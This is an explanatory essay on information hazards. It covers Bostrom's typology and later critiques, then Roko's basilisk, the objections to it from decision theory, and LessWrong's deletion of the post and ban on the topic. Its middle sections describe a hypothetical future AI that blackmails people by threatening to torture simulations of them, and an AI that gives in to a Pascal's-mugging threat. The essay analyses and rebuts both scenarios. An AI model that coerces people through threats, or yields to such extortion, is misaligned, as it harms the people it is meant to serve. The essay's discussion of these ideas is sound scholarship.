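# Roko's basilisk, Bostrom's typology and the debate over information hazards

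## How true information can do harm: Bostrom's typology

An information hazard, or infohazard, is a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, coined the term and sorted these risks into about thirty kinds. Researchers in biosecurity and AI now use the term. Its best-known supposed example dates from July 2010, when a user called Roko argued on an internet forum that a future AI might punish people who knew it could exist and did not help to create it. The forum's founder deleted the post, and readers came to call the argument Roko's basilisk.

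The forum is LessWrong, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. It is the main meeting place of the rationalist community, a loose group of people who study probability, decision theory and the psychology of error in the hope of reasoning and acting better. Yudkowsky's research organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was still called the Singularity Institute in 2010. The community overlaps with effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most. Part of that movement works on risks from AI and pandemics.

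Bostrom drafted his paper before Roko's post, so it was not a reply to Roko, although accounts of the subject usually date it to 2011, as the EA Forum's *Information hazard* entry does. The Internet Archive copied a draft, Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2009), on 22 December 2009, seven months before the post. That draft already contains the definition and a passage on blackmail that bears closely on Roko's argument.

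In *Information Hazards* (2011), Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that could cause harm or "enable some agent" to cause it. He leaves out false information because most of the ways it hurts people are obvious. For example, someone who believes a carcinogenic drug is safe may take it. He also leaves out commands, such as a dictator's order to invade, because the harm they do does not come from anything the listeners learn. He allows that a hazard can depend on the point of view. When the police find out where a criminal is hiding, the criminal faces an information hazard, though everyone else may be glad of it.

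Bostrom expects some resistance to the idea that true information can do harm, since hardly anyone today defends ignorance. Yet people often maintain it on purpose. Courts keep newspaper reports from jurors, drug trials don't tell patients who is getting the placebo, and voters mark their ballots in private.

### Six ways for information to travel

Bostrom first sorts hazards by what passes from one person to another.

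| Mode | What spreads | Example from Bostrom |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Specific details | The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen |
| Idea | A general idea without the details | Using a fission reaction to make a bomb |
| Attention | A pointer to something already public | Debate about defence against viral attack, which shows an attacker where to look |
| Template | A model for others to copy | A bad role model |
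| Signaling | A fact about the sender | Work on a topic that attracts crackpots, which can make a serious scholar look like one |
| Evocation | A manner of telling | A vivid account that stirs up states of mind that dry prose leaves alone |

An idea can do harm even without the details, because a capable developer will work them out. Sometimes just knowing that something is possible can do harm. Once one country has exploded a nuclear bomb, every other country knows that the effort to build one need not be wasted.

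Attention hazard is the least intuitive of the six and matters most for what happened on LessWrong. An attacker has countless ways to do damage and must find a good one. Anyone who points to a promising area helps the attacker, even if every fact involved is already in a library. There is some historical evidence for this. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) reports that Japan took the Geneva Protocol's public repudiation of biological weapons as a sign that the Western powers thought such weapons useful, and that American worry about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own programme.

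Suppressing harmful information is difficult because people notice the attempt. Bostrom warned in the 2009 draft that "clumsy attempts to suppress discussion often backfire", since an adversary who discovers a secret will infer that it is worth having. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

### Kinds of harm

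Bostrom's second classification sorts the same hazards by their effect. A pathogen's genetic sequence, for example, is a data hazard by mode, and by effect it may be an enemy hazard, a development hazard or both. Many of the kinds on the list have little to do with danger in the ordinary sense. One is the spoiler, such as the result of a football match that someone meant to watch later. Seven of the kinds matter for the debate over Roko's post and over secrecy in research.

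An *enemy hazard* arises when an opponent learns something and grows stronger, as when a burglar finds out when a family will be away. Bostrom argues that a country far ahead of its rivals might be safer if it slowed its military research, if it cannot keep more than about one generation of more advanced weapons secret from them. Faster research would not widen its lead for long, and it would push both sides towards more destructive weapons.

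A *commitment hazard* is the risk that learning something will weaken a person's own ability to commit credibly to a course of action. Bostrom's first example is blackmail. A blackmailer has no hold on his target until she believes he has something damaging to release. Her ignorance works like a promise never to pay, and is more reliable than a spoken promise because she cannot give in to a threat she has not heard of. The game of chicken has the same structure. Two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who puts on a blindfold can no longer judge when to swerve, so an opponent who sees the blindfold and prefers losing to crashing will give way. If a threat can reach only those who know of it, telling people about it exposes them to it, and this is why Roko's argument looked dangerous.

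A *knowing-too-much hazard* arises when someone becomes our enemy because of what we know. Stalin's second wife, Nadezhda Alliluyeva, killed herself in 1932, and officials said she had died of appendicitis. Two doctors refused to sign the false death certificate. A court later sentenced both to death in a trial supposedly about something else. Roko's imagined AI would likewise single out people for having known about it.

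A *norm hazard* is the risk that information will disrupt expectations that people share. Someone who believes that most officials are honest has good reason to be honest too, but would be foolish to follow the rules in a corrupt country. True information about how others behave can therefore move a society from a good pattern of conduct to a bad one.

An *ideological hazard* arises when a truth combines with a false belief to cause harm. In Bostrom's example, Bob is committed to following every instruction in a certain scripture, but has not noticed that one of them is to drink sea water. A friend truthfully points it out, and Bob drinks sea water and becomes ill.

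The simplest *psychological reaction hazard* is bad news. In Bostrom's example, a mother is on her deathbed while her only son is away at war. He died some days ago, and a letter with the news is on its way. If it is late, she will die in peace. Bostrom claims only that the letter would hurt her in one respect, not that it ought to be late. She may need to change her will, and on some moral theories a person's life goes worse if she is ignorant of what she cares about most, even if she is content. In *Information hazards*, a LessWrong thread about the paper, one reader could not imagine ever being saddened by the truth, and another congratulated them on having transcended the human condition.

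In a related type of hazard, a sensation harms the brain directly. In 1997, ambulances took 685 children to hospital after a Japanese cartoon showed an explosion with a strobe effect, though Bostrom notes that mass hysteria may account for some of the cases. Flashing images that set off seizures are the closest real equivalent of a *basilisk*, an idea or image that harms whoever takes it in. This sense of the word dates back to David Langford's 1988 story "BLIT".

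*Development hazard*, finally, comes from the growth of knowledge itself, independent of any particular rival. Quantum theory made the atomic bomb possible, though the physicists who worked it out were not building a weapon. The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed perhaps 200,000 people. Bostrom excuses the early physicists because they had little precedent to learn from. He is harder on his own generation, which has that precedent and works in fields, such as biotechnology and AI, that could end in catastrophe. He counts machines that surpass human intelligence among the possible threats to humanity's existence.

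### The Glastonbury example

Most of these hazards depend on an enemy, a mistake or a painful fact. Bostrom's most instructive example, the *information cascade*, involves none of these. In a cascade, people choose one after another, and each can see what earlier people chose but not why.

Hundreds of fans are driving to the Glastonbury music festival. They come to a junction where vandals have wrecked the signs. Each driver has a dim memory of the way, which is correct with probability 2/3. The first two cars turn right. The third driver's memory points left. If the first two drivers each followed their own memory, two memories point right and one points left, so the odds that the right-hand road is correct are (2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3) to (1/3 × 1/3 × 2/3), or 2 to 1. The third driver therefore turns right as well. The fourth driver learns nothing from the third car, which would have turned right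 whatever its driver remembered. The same calculation therefore leads the fourth driver, and every later one, to turn right.

Bostrom puts the chance that all the fans get lost at 1/9, which is the chance, before anyone has reached the junction, that the first two drivers will both be wrong (1/3 × 1/3). The chance is higher once two drivers have agreed. Two drivers are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9, so the chance that an agreeing pair is wrong is (1/9) / (1/9 + 4/9), or 1/5. In the long run, the chance that the fans follow a wrong pair is also 1/5, because if the first two drivers disagree, their evidence cancels out and the next two start afresh, until eventually a pair agrees and everyone behind follows it.

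Now suppose there is thick fog. Nobody can see the car in front, so each driver goes by their own memory, and almost certainly about 2/3 of them arrive. That is enough for the festival to start, and the rest can find it by following the music. In clear weather, if all the fans take the wrong road, the organisers cancel the festival.

It is reasonable for each driver to look at the cars ahead. A driver who follows two cars that agree is right four times in five, compared with two times in three for a driver who guesses alone. But the drivers who follow are all wrong on the same occasions. Fog keeps their guesses varied and independent, which the group needs more than any one driver needs a better guess.

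### What Bostrom recommends

Bostrom set out to catalogue the ways information can do harm. He deliberately did not try to measure how common or serious the harms are, or to weigh them against the benefits of knowledge, and he says that both would have to be done before any considered policy. A long list of hazards is therefore not an argument for secrecy, though it is easy to read it as one.

In his closing discussion, Bostrom argues that the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing, because the benefits of information may be so large that society still produces too little of it even after counting the harm. Where a response is needed, suppression is only one option. A person or a funder can put less effort into finding something out, and a writer can choose a safer format. Where the danger comes from partial knowledge, as with some ideological hazards, the remedy may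 be to provide the missing information. Bob, for example, would be better off with a good argument against taking his scripture literally.

Bostrom is also wary of the people who would run a system of secrecy. He quotes Arthur Kantrowitz, whose essay "The Weapon of Openness" describes a culture in which access to deeper secrets brings higher status, which gives insiders a personal interest in keeping things classified. Bostrom adds that restrictions on information have often served special interests. Kantrowitz thought that openness in peacetime would make a country stronger, even in purely military terms.

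Bostrom ends the paper with two opposed positions and doesn't choose between them. The first is that universities should give up their unconditional devotion to truth and ask which fields to promote, which to leave alone and which perhaps to impede. Outsiders would have to take part in these decisions, since scholars are biased in favour of their own subjects. The second is that true information can do harm, but humanity is still better off with free inquiry than with anyone's attempt to steer it. Bostrom observes that perhaps the strongest reason for an uncompromising version of the second position is itself an information hazard, which he calls a norm hazard. Norms of honest inquiry are precious and fragile, and people who grant themselves convenient exceptions may wear them away. Defenders of free speech can therefore accept the whole typology and use it to argue their case.

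### Criticism and later refinements

The most common complaint about Bostrom's definition is that it is too broad. In *What are information hazards?* (Convergence Analysis, 2020), Michael Aird points out that the definition requires only a risk of harm, so a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology is an information hazard even if the technology turns out to be safe. Aird suggests the term "potential information hazard" for cases where nobody has a specific harm in mind, so that the original label doesn't cover all of biology. A reader replied that without some such limit, all basic research would qualify and the concept would become rather vacuous. Aird also objects that people often use the term too narrowly, for only the knowledge that harms the person who has it, as a basilisk does. The most worrying cases, such as instructions for making a pathogen, endanger other people.

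Others have found thirty categories too many to work with. Will Bradshaw (2020), in *Information hazards: a very simple typology*, reduces them to three, adapting a scheme of Anders Sandberg's. Capability hazards give someone new power to do harm. Direct hazards hurt whoever learns the information, and Bradshaw includes here "a certain well-known example from the rationality community", which is almost certainly Roko's basilisk. Mindset hazards are truths that lead people to act badly because of their other beliefs or biases. The scheme is easier to remember than Bostrom's, though Bradshaw admits that the categories overlap. He also explains that people often argue about mindset hazards because calling something one asserts both that it is true and that the people who act on it are acting badly, and someone will usually dispute one of those claims.

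A list of kinds of hazard does not help readers judge how much a particular disclosure matters. Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, offers some scales for this, including the size of the possible harm, how soon it could happen, how easily people can get the knowledge and how much skill they need. Lewis and colleagues go further and argue that the danger also depends on who might learn the information and what it adds to what is already available. A design that only a state could build is harmless in the hands of a lone terrorist. There is little point in hiding a discovery from a few expert enemies who would soon make it themselves, but even an easy discovery may be worth hiding if the likely enemies are many and unskilled, because most of them would never make it. This approach improves on the typology because it considers particular people and what they can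 already do.

The restriction to truth is harder to settle. El Mawas, in *Information Hazards as Activity and Content* (2025), uses the same term for anything whose content undermines the search for truth, which includes the falsehoods that Bostrom excludes. Forum users also often call an idea an infohazard without knowing whether it is true, and someone who must decide quickly whether to leave a post up may have no time to find out. If Roko's argument is unsound, Bostrom's definition does not cover its conclusion. The definition may still cover the fact that such an argument exists, because that fact can frighten a reader who already holds certain beliefs, much as Bob is harmed by an accurate report of what his scripture contains.

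## Roko's argument and the objections to it

For Roko's threat to work, a machine that does not exist yet would have to influence people alive now without sending anything back in time. Roko thought he had found a way in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose, and especially in a theory that Yudkowsky had developed.

### Playing against a copy of oneself

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) describe a version in which a player faces her psychological twin. The two cannot communicate, but both know that they reason in exactly the same way.

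| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | $1,000,000 each | Player gets nothing, twin gets $1,001,000 |
| **Player defects** | Player gets $1,001,000, twin gets nothing | $1,000 each |

Under causal decision theory, the academic standard, an agent picks the act that will physically bring about the best results. Nothing the player does can affect what happens in the other room. She gains an extra $1,000 by defecting whether her twin cooperates or defects, so she defects. Her twin reasons the same way, and each leaves with $1,000.

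Yudkowsky thought this was a mistake, because the twins cannot choose differently. *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) treats the decision-maker as a computation that may run in more than one place. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, he summarizes the theory as saying that an agent should choose as though it controlled the output of that computation. The player then has only two outcomes to compare, $1,000,000 each and $1,000 each, and so cooperates. No signal passes between the rooms. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the twins to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which both show 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048 though neither affects the other.

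The copy need not be perfect. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) recommends cooperating even with an opponent who makes the same choice only 90% of the time. With the payoffs above, cooperating would then earn $900,000 on average and defecting $101,000. A good predictor can also take the twin's place, since it has a model of how the player decides. Many decision theorists hold that defecting is rational even against an exact copy, so Roko was relying on a disputed theory.

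LessWrong's 2015 article on the basilisk explains how a theory of cooperation might also permit blackmail. Alice lives now, and Bob is a program that will exist later. Bob will do things Alice likes if she leaves him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she doesn't. Alice has read Bob's source code and is certain that he will exist. If the code shows that Bob reasons causally, she need not worry, because he will not waste effort punishing a decision she has already made. But if Bob follows timeless decision theory, he may notice that Alice has, in effect, a copy of him in her head. Her decision and his are then linked, much as the twins' are, and a policy of punishing her may seem worthwhile. This is *acausal blackmail*, a threat that works because the victim predicts the threatener's behaviour, without any message or physical influence passing between them.

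Roko also took the AI's goal from Yudkowsky, who had proposed that a benevolent AI should pursue humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV). This is roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought further.

### What Roko wrote

Roko published "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick" on 23 July 2010. The day before, he had written about donors who struggle to give all they can to the cause without neglecting the people they love. RationalWiki, a site hostile to LessWrong, preserves the main passage of the 23 July post in its article *Roko's basilisk*.

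The argument begins with an AI that follows CEV. About 150,000 people die every day, and a powerful, benevolent AI could save many of them, so it would have reason to want to exist sooner. It would also want humanity to avoid existential risks, meaning threats to human survival, for long enough to build the AI. Donations made in 2010 could help with both, and donors would give more if they foresaw being punished for giving too little. Roko therefore thought the AI might have committed itself to punishing everyone who had known about existential risks but "didn't give 100% of their disposable incomes" to reducing them.

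This kind of threat can influence only people who foresee it, so punishing those who had never heard of existential risk would achieve nothing. Donors who have worked out the argument can respond to it, and Roko concluded that the AI was "even more likely to want to punish" them. He imagined a future that would be pleasant for people who had ignored the problem and hellish for perhaps the less generous half of those who had worked on it. According to RationalWiki, the AI would punish the dead by simulating them, so the threat also depends on readers accepting that a simulation's suffering would be their own. Roko admitted that this would be unjust, but thought that a utilitarian, who judges acts by their effect on total welfare, would accept this sort of injustice.

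The trick in the title was Roko's proposed way to avoid punishment. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality. A donor who buys a lottery ticket and firmly commits to giving any winnings to AI research will therefore win in some branch. Roko thought that this would satisfy the AI for the price of a ticket. But the AI seems to lose by this arrangement, because lotteries pay out less than they take in. Across all the branches, the scheme raises less for AI research than donating the ticket money directly.

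Roko concluded that nobody should build such an AI, though people often report his post as an appeal for donations. Rob Bensinger, in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015), quotes an exchange that shows this. A commenter objected that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the Singularity Institute, not more money. Roko replied that he was "on the side of the mob with pitchforks" and wanted to replace CEV with a goal that ruled out threats against people who reduce existential risk. Bensinger explains that someone who argues that P implies Q may be arguing against P. Roko argued that this AI would torture donors, and took that as a reason not to build it. The misreading is understandable, though, since the same post describes donors giving more out of fear and offers them a cheap way to comply.

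### The threat as a game

A small game shows what the threat would need to work. Suppose that the AI gains g = 10 if a target helps create it, and loses c = 1, perhaps in computing power, if it punishes a target who did not help. Suppose also that the target will help only if she feels threatened.

By the time the AI exists, the target has either helped or not. Punishing her lowers the AI's payoff by 1 and cannot change the past, so an AI that reasons causally does not punish her.

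Now suppose that the AI is certain to carry out its threat, and let p be the chance that the threat makes the target help. The AI gains g with probability p and otherwise pays c to punish her. The threat is worth making if

pg > (1 − p)c.

With these numbers, the threat benefits the AI if p is greater than 1/11, or about 9%, so it is worth making even if nine targets in ten ignore it. Roko was therefore right on one point, that an AI might gain from threatening people if it could bind itself in a way they could see.

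But if the target cannot tell a binding threat from a bluff, the AI does better by bluffing, because she is equally likely to help either way and a bluffing AI never uses resources on punishment. The table shows the AI's average gain.

| AI's policy | p = 1/2 | p = 1/20 | p = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Binding threat | 4.5 | −0.45 | −1 |
| Bluff that the target cannot detect | 5 | 0.5 | 0 |

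A target who works this out will not take seriously a threat she cannot check, so p will fall. In the last column, the AI knows that the target ignores threats. A binding threat then brings the AI only a loss and a bluff achieves nothing, so if bluffing takes any effort, the AI does best by making no threat.

Roko's AI also cannot commit itself to its threat before its target decides, because it does not exist yet. An ordinary blackmailer can do this, for example by leaving the photographs with a lawyer who has instructions to publish them. For the AI's threat to work, the target would have to know in advance that people will build an AI that carries it out.

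### Yudkowsky's objections

In a 2014 Reddit comment quoted in LessWrong's article, Yudkowsky first objected that the AI gains nothing by carrying out its threat, because the future cannot cause the past. He conceded that his own work weakens this objection. Anyone who thinks that twins in separate rooms should cooperate already accepts that an agent can have a reason to act without any causal link.

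His objection about knowledge is stronger. The twins can cooperate because each knows how the other reasons, and Alice can be blackmailed only because she has read Bob's code. Nobody has read the code of a future superintelligence. Yudkowsky wrote that no one on Earth, himself included, knew enough to set themselves up for this kind of blackmail even if they tried. He also pointed out that the AI would much prefer to bluff, so that people believed in the threat without it using any resources to carry it out. He mentioned other obstacles but would not describe them, in case someone found a way round them. The public case against the argument does not depend on them, since a person who cannot tell a real threat from a bluff gives the AI no reason to make a real one.

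In his first reply to Roko, in 2010, Yudkowsky had also proposed a policy of accepting acausal trades that benefit both sides and ignoring all acausal blackmail. A target who follows this policy falls in the last column of the table. Soares and Fallenstein give an example of how such a policy can help. A researcher can read the source code of an AI that trades on the stock market and can predict perfectly what it will do. She has a virus that would crash the market, costing her and the AI at least $150 million each, unless the AI pays her $100 million within a day. She will release it only if she is quite sure that the AI will pay. An AI that reasons causally pays once the virus is out, since $100 million is less than $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases it. She would not release it against an AI that would refuse to pay. The causal reasoner is the one open to blackmail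 in this example, although popular accounts of the basilisk present timeless decision theory as the dangerous belief.

Not everyone agrees that refusing to pay is rational. The review *On Functional Decision Theory* explains that Yudkowsky and Soares reverse the usual verdict on such cases because they judge a pattern of behaviour by how well it serves the agent. Their opponents judge the act at the moment of choice, when the virus is already running and paying is cheaper than refusing. The two sides can therefore disagree about what the AI should do even if they agree on all the facts of the example.

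Yudkowsky also rejected Roko's picture of a benevolent AI. He put the chance that such an AI would torture people who had not helped at about zero, because torture and blackmail offend the human values it would exist to serve. He wrote that if he expected a design to behave that way, he would build a different one, as Roko was asking. This objection does not apply to AIs with other goals.

Some objections do not depend on decision theory. To simulate someone long dead, the AI would need an enormous amount of data that no longer exists. RationalWiki also cites the novelist Charles Stross, who observed that if AIs improve themselves over many generations, people alive now will have contributed only very indirectly to the final one. He compared punishing them to punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother for having children.

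### Pascal's wager and the opposite AI

The mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should live as though God exists, because devotion requires a finite sacrifice and heaven is an infinite reward. The anthropologist Beth Singler, in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2018), examines what Roko's thought experiment owes to older religious arguments of this kind. A standard reply to Pascal is that there may be other gods, including one who punishes people for feigning belief in the hope of reward. This objection also applies to Roko's argument, though the likeness alone does not show that he was wrong.

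Yudkowsky made the same point in the original discussion, where he noted that an opposing AI was just as reasonable to postulate. Suppose that helping costs a target h and that punishment would cost her D. Let q be the chance of an AI that punishes people who did not help, and r the chance of one that punishes people who did. Helping is worthwhile only if

(q − r)D > h.

If she has no reason to think q is larger than r, the left side is zero and she should keep her money. In 2020 Roko compared his argument to Pascal's wager and said it failed for this reason.

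The reply works only if q and r are almost exactly equal. If the punishment is a trillion times worse than the burden of helping, a difference of slightly more than one in a trillion is enough to make helping the better choice, and a nervous reader might think that an AI is at least a little more likely to punish those who ignored it than those who helped it. Yudkowsky and Bostrom have discussed this problem as *Pascal's mugging*, in which someone demands a small payment and backs the demand with an enormous threat that is almost certainly empty. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) gives the example of a stranger who threatens an AI that cares only about paperclips with their eradication across the universe. The AI may give in even if it thinks the threat has only a one in a trillion chance of being real. Roko's estimate of his own danger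 was far higher, at something like 1 in 500.

A policy of refusal deals with the remainder better than the opposite-AI objection does. Pascal's God will judge people whether or not the thought of hell changes their behaviour, so ignoring hell protects nobody. Roko's AI would punish people only because the threat makes them help, so a person who predictably ignores the threat removes the AI's motive to punish them, however large D is.

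### What nobody had proved

Refusal protects the target only if the threatener's choice depends on the target's. If the researcher in the stock-market example released her virus regardless, an AI that refused would lose $50 million more than one that paid. A threatener might therefore try to commit first to punishing everyone who refuses, so that the target is better off giving in. Each side would then have a reason to commit before the other, a situation decision theorists call a *commitment race*.

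Yudkowsky's answer uses the ultimatum game, in which two people must agree on how to divide a sum of money, here $10, or both get nothing. If Yudkowsky thinks $5 is fair and the other player demands $6, he accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand then earns the other player slightly less than $5 on average (5/6 × $6 = $5), so they gain nothing by being greedy, however early they commit to the demand. Yudkowsky expects the correct version of this reasoning to cover every such case, but he does not claim to have proved it.

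In a 2015 article, LessWrong acknowledged that no one had formally solved the problem of defining an equilibrium free of blackmail. No one had shown that agents who follow timeless decision theory, or any theory like it, give in to threats either. Soares and Fallenstein wrote in the same year that there was still no satisfactory theory of what would happen if an agent chose differently, which any general proof would need. Two years later, Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory, which develops the same idea, and argued that agents who follow it resist extortion.

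They support this with specific dilemmas. In one, a homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor writes to ask her for $1,000, having sent the letter only because either the house is sound and she will pay, or it has termites and she will not. Paying cannot remove termites, so she should refuse. The example assumes that the predictor is honest and accurate. A proof that covered all threats could not rely on these assumptions, and would also need a general way to tell a threat from an offer.

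This gap matters more to people who design AIs than to readers of Roko's post. Two AIs that could inspect each other's code might be able to make such threats, but a human reader cannot inspect the code of an AI that nobody has written.

### What kind of hazard it is

If Roko's argument worked, it would be a commitment hazard. The harm would fall on the person who learned of the threat, and Michael Aird of Convergence Analysis has suggested calling such information a "knowledge hazard".

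Because the argument fails, its conclusion falls outside Bostrom's definition, which covers only true information. But it is true that people make the argument, and learning this can frighten readers or mislead them into thinking that timeless decision theory requires them to obey.

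## The deletion, the ban and what they did

Roko had mentioned in his post that one person at the Singularity Institute was so worried about the AI's threat that they had terrible nightmares. Yudkowsky quoted that sentence at the top of his reply, which Singler's *Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?* dates to 24 July 2010, the day after the post appeared. He called Roko an idiot and told readers, in capitals, not to think about superintelligences that might blackmail them in enough detail to give those superintelligences a motive. He said he removed the post because it might give people nightmares and might give distant superintelligences a reason to carry out threats against anyone who imagined them in sufficient detail. He added that he doubted anyone foolish enough to try this knew the necessary detail, and that he was not sure he knew it himself.

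According to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, Yudkowsky deleted the post and the whole discussion under it within four hours. He wrote in a notice that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers", and that this would be reason enough to remove it even if everything in it was false, which he hoped was the case. He also banned all discussion of the topic.

Roko left the site and deleted everything he had written there. He came back briefly a few months later and wrote that he wished he had never found the link that first led him to these ideas. Another user recalled that Roko had come to agree, after some discussion, that spreading the argument was dangerous. Over the next five years, moderators removed comments on the subject, sometimes in sweeps that left pages full of deletion marks. Many of the removed comments argued against Roko.

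### The dispute on LessWrong

In the autumn of 2010, a user called waitingforgodel responded to the ban by vowing to raise existential risk by 0.0001% every time a moderator censored a post or comment. Seven weeks later, in the December post *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours*, waitingforgodel announced that Yudkowsky had just deleted a post and that the risk had gone up twenty minutes later. The method was to email or telephone American conservatives in support of a law that the user thought would make the first powerful AI more likely to be harmful. The user denied that this was blackmail and compared it to a fine for driving without a seat belt, where the penalty is known in advance.

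One critic calculated that, under the vow, each deletion would kill an average of 6,790 people, since an increase of 0.0001% is one chance in a million and the world then had about 6.79 billion people. Others pointed out that this was a minimum because it left out everyone who would never be born. The critic doubted that the emails had any such effect, and nobody could have measured it. Yudkowsky had said that people should ignore acausal blackmail, and he ignored the vow and went on deleting. waitingforgodel promised to continue anyway.

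Other users debated the ban itself. The commenter who defended it most carefully said people distrust censorship because a censor is usually suppressing either facts that would lose him support or instructions for something he wants to prevent. Website owners who delete Viagra advertisements are doing neither, and hardly anyone calls that censorship. For unusual cases like these, the commenter proposed asking whether the material is true and whether an informed reader would want to see it. By this test, Roko's post did not deserve protection if it was false, and if it was true, no informed person would want to read it, because reading it would put people in danger. The commenter concluded that spreading it was bad either way.

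Several users found gaps in this reasoning. One replied that many false claims belong on a public forum because it is useful to understand why they are false and why someone might believe them. The same user added that the ban also removed true statements about where Roko had gone wrong. Another asked whether moderators should delete posts about Pascal's wager in case someone believed it. A third pointed out that the test would permit the censorship of most fiction, and the commenter conceded that a censor also needs some positive reason to act. Another weakness of the argument is that Roko's post criticised an AI design proposed by Yudkowsky, the founder of the Singularity Institute. Whatever his motive, the deletion looked like the ordinary kind of censorship that people are right to distrust.

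Supporters of the ban were also at a disadvantage in the debate, because they could not explain why the idea was dangerous without describing it. One of them wrote that this was stressful, since opponents who thought the idea harmless could speak faster and less carefully. A reader answered that supporters who could not give details could persuade people only by appealing to authority. Some users were content to rely on authority. One had never read the post but was pleased that Yudkowsky had removed it, partly because Yudkowsky was the better decision theorist.

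Others found the appeal to authority most alarming. One user warned that the reason "it might increase the chance of a harmful AI" could justify almost anything. Another asked what would stop people who reasoned this way from killing a million others if their estimates favoured it, and wondered whether Yudkowsky's movement was a bigger danger than the AI. A third thought this fear was mistaken but blamed the deletion for causing it.

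### How the story spread

A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added a paragraph about it to a RationalWiki article on LessWrong. The editor described an idea so horrible that the forum had to censor it to protect its members' sanity, and added that "they really do believe that". The editor had inferred this from Yudkowsky's comments. As LessWrong later acknowledged, the ban prevented its users from correcting the account, and RationalWiki remained the main source on the subject for several years.

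A LessWrong user coined the name "Roko's basilisk" in early 2011, and Google searches for it began to climb in late 2012. In July 2014, *Slate* published David Auerbach's article "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". Auerbach argued that the idea was dangerous only to people who had already committed themselves to timeless decision theory, and that at least some LessWrong members had. That November, the webcomic xkcd mentioned the basilisk. In *Todays xkcd*, a LessWrong thread about the comic, one user complained that Yudkowsky's reaction had damaged the forum's reputation and spread the idea to "probably a hundred more people", a number that was far too low.

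LessWrong lifted the ban in October 2015 and published its own article on the argument, accompanied by Rob Bensinger's *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko’s basilisk*. Bensinger objected that Auerbach had described LessWrong's users as "freaked out" without asking how many of them, if any, believed the argument. The main evidence that users were freaked out was the ban. This is a fair criticism of *Slate*, though the forum had made it hard for any journalist to find out what users believed.

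By then the ban had become part of the idea's appeal. In 2018 the singer Grimes and Elon Musk met through a pun on "rococo" and "Roko", and newspapers explained the basilisk to readers who had never heard of LessWrong. The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* was one of many explanations. In March 2025, the website IFLScience still introduced *Roko's basilisk* as a banned thought experiment that people might regret reading about.

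### Yudkowsky's later explanation

Yudkowsky gave a fuller account on Reddit, which LessWrong quotes at length. He wrote that he was shocked that Roko, believing he had found an idea that would lead future AIs to torture anyone who thought of it, had immediately put it on the public internet. In his shock, he "very foolishly yelled" at Roko. Yudkowsky said he never considered that Roko might be right about a benevolent AI, but he thought one of a large class of similar arguments might survive the obvious objections. He saw no benefit to anyone in learning about such arguments, so he thought it hardly mattered how likely any of them was to work. He compared the case to Langford's story "BLIT", in which the villains paint a deadly image on walls and the heroes try to erase it.

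Some readers do not believe this. One commenter on Bensinger's post quoted the most alarmed lines from the 2010 reply, including "You have to be really clever to come up with a genuinely dangerous thought", and concluded that something close to Roko's argument had frightened Yudkowsky. The 2010 texts partly support both sides. They show that Yudkowsky thought Roko might have given superintelligences a motive for blackmail, but also that he doubted anyone knew enough to be at risk and hoped the whole thing was false. They do not show that he rejected Roko's view of a benevolent AI from the start. He later admitted that he should have made this clear, and readers were unlikely to infer it from a reply written largely in capitals.

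His claim that exposure had no benefit is weaker. The same commenter argued that if an AI design might lead to torture, the people working on it need to know, so that they can refute the argument or abandon the design. In 2010 LessWrong was the main place where such people talked. Bensinger replied that if the danger was real, Roko should have raised it in private first, and if it was not, the argument was too poor to be important. The commenter then asked whom Roko should have told. There was no private list of everyone who might build an advanced AI, and Roko had no particular reason to trust the Singularity Institute to deal with the problem. Bensinger's position does not justify five years of silence, but it is still the more sensible one for the first few days, since a handful of competent people could have checked the argument privately and published the result.

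Bensinger did not defend the ban either. He argued that if Yudkowsky thought someone could repair Roko's argument, Yudkowsky should not have drawn attention to it by scolding Roko in public. If Yudkowsky thought nobody could, or came to think so after more analysis, continuing the ban was a poor way to teach people to be careful with real hazards. The point about scolding is hard to answer, because a private message might have been enough, since Roko apparently came to think the post was dangerous. Yudkowsky himself has called removing the post "a huge mistake".

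### The evidence of distress

There is little evidence of how many people the post hurt, which makes the ban harder to defend. Roko knew of one person with nightmares, who had presumably been worrying before Roko published anything. In his notice, Yudkowsky mentioned "at least some readers" but gave no number. For a time Wikipedia reported that, according to Yudkowsky, the idea had caused nervous breakdowns, but a former Wikipedia administrator found that none of the three cited sources supported this. A newspaper had printed a rumour that one reader had a breakdown, which the administrator thought was a distorted version of Roko's sentence about nightmares.

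The comments on *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours* are more useful, because people who had read the post describe their own reactions. Two said it was the only thing they knew that they wished they didn't. Another had looked it up because the secrecy made them nervous, and regretted it. Others thought it was silly, and one of them said this reaction seemed common.

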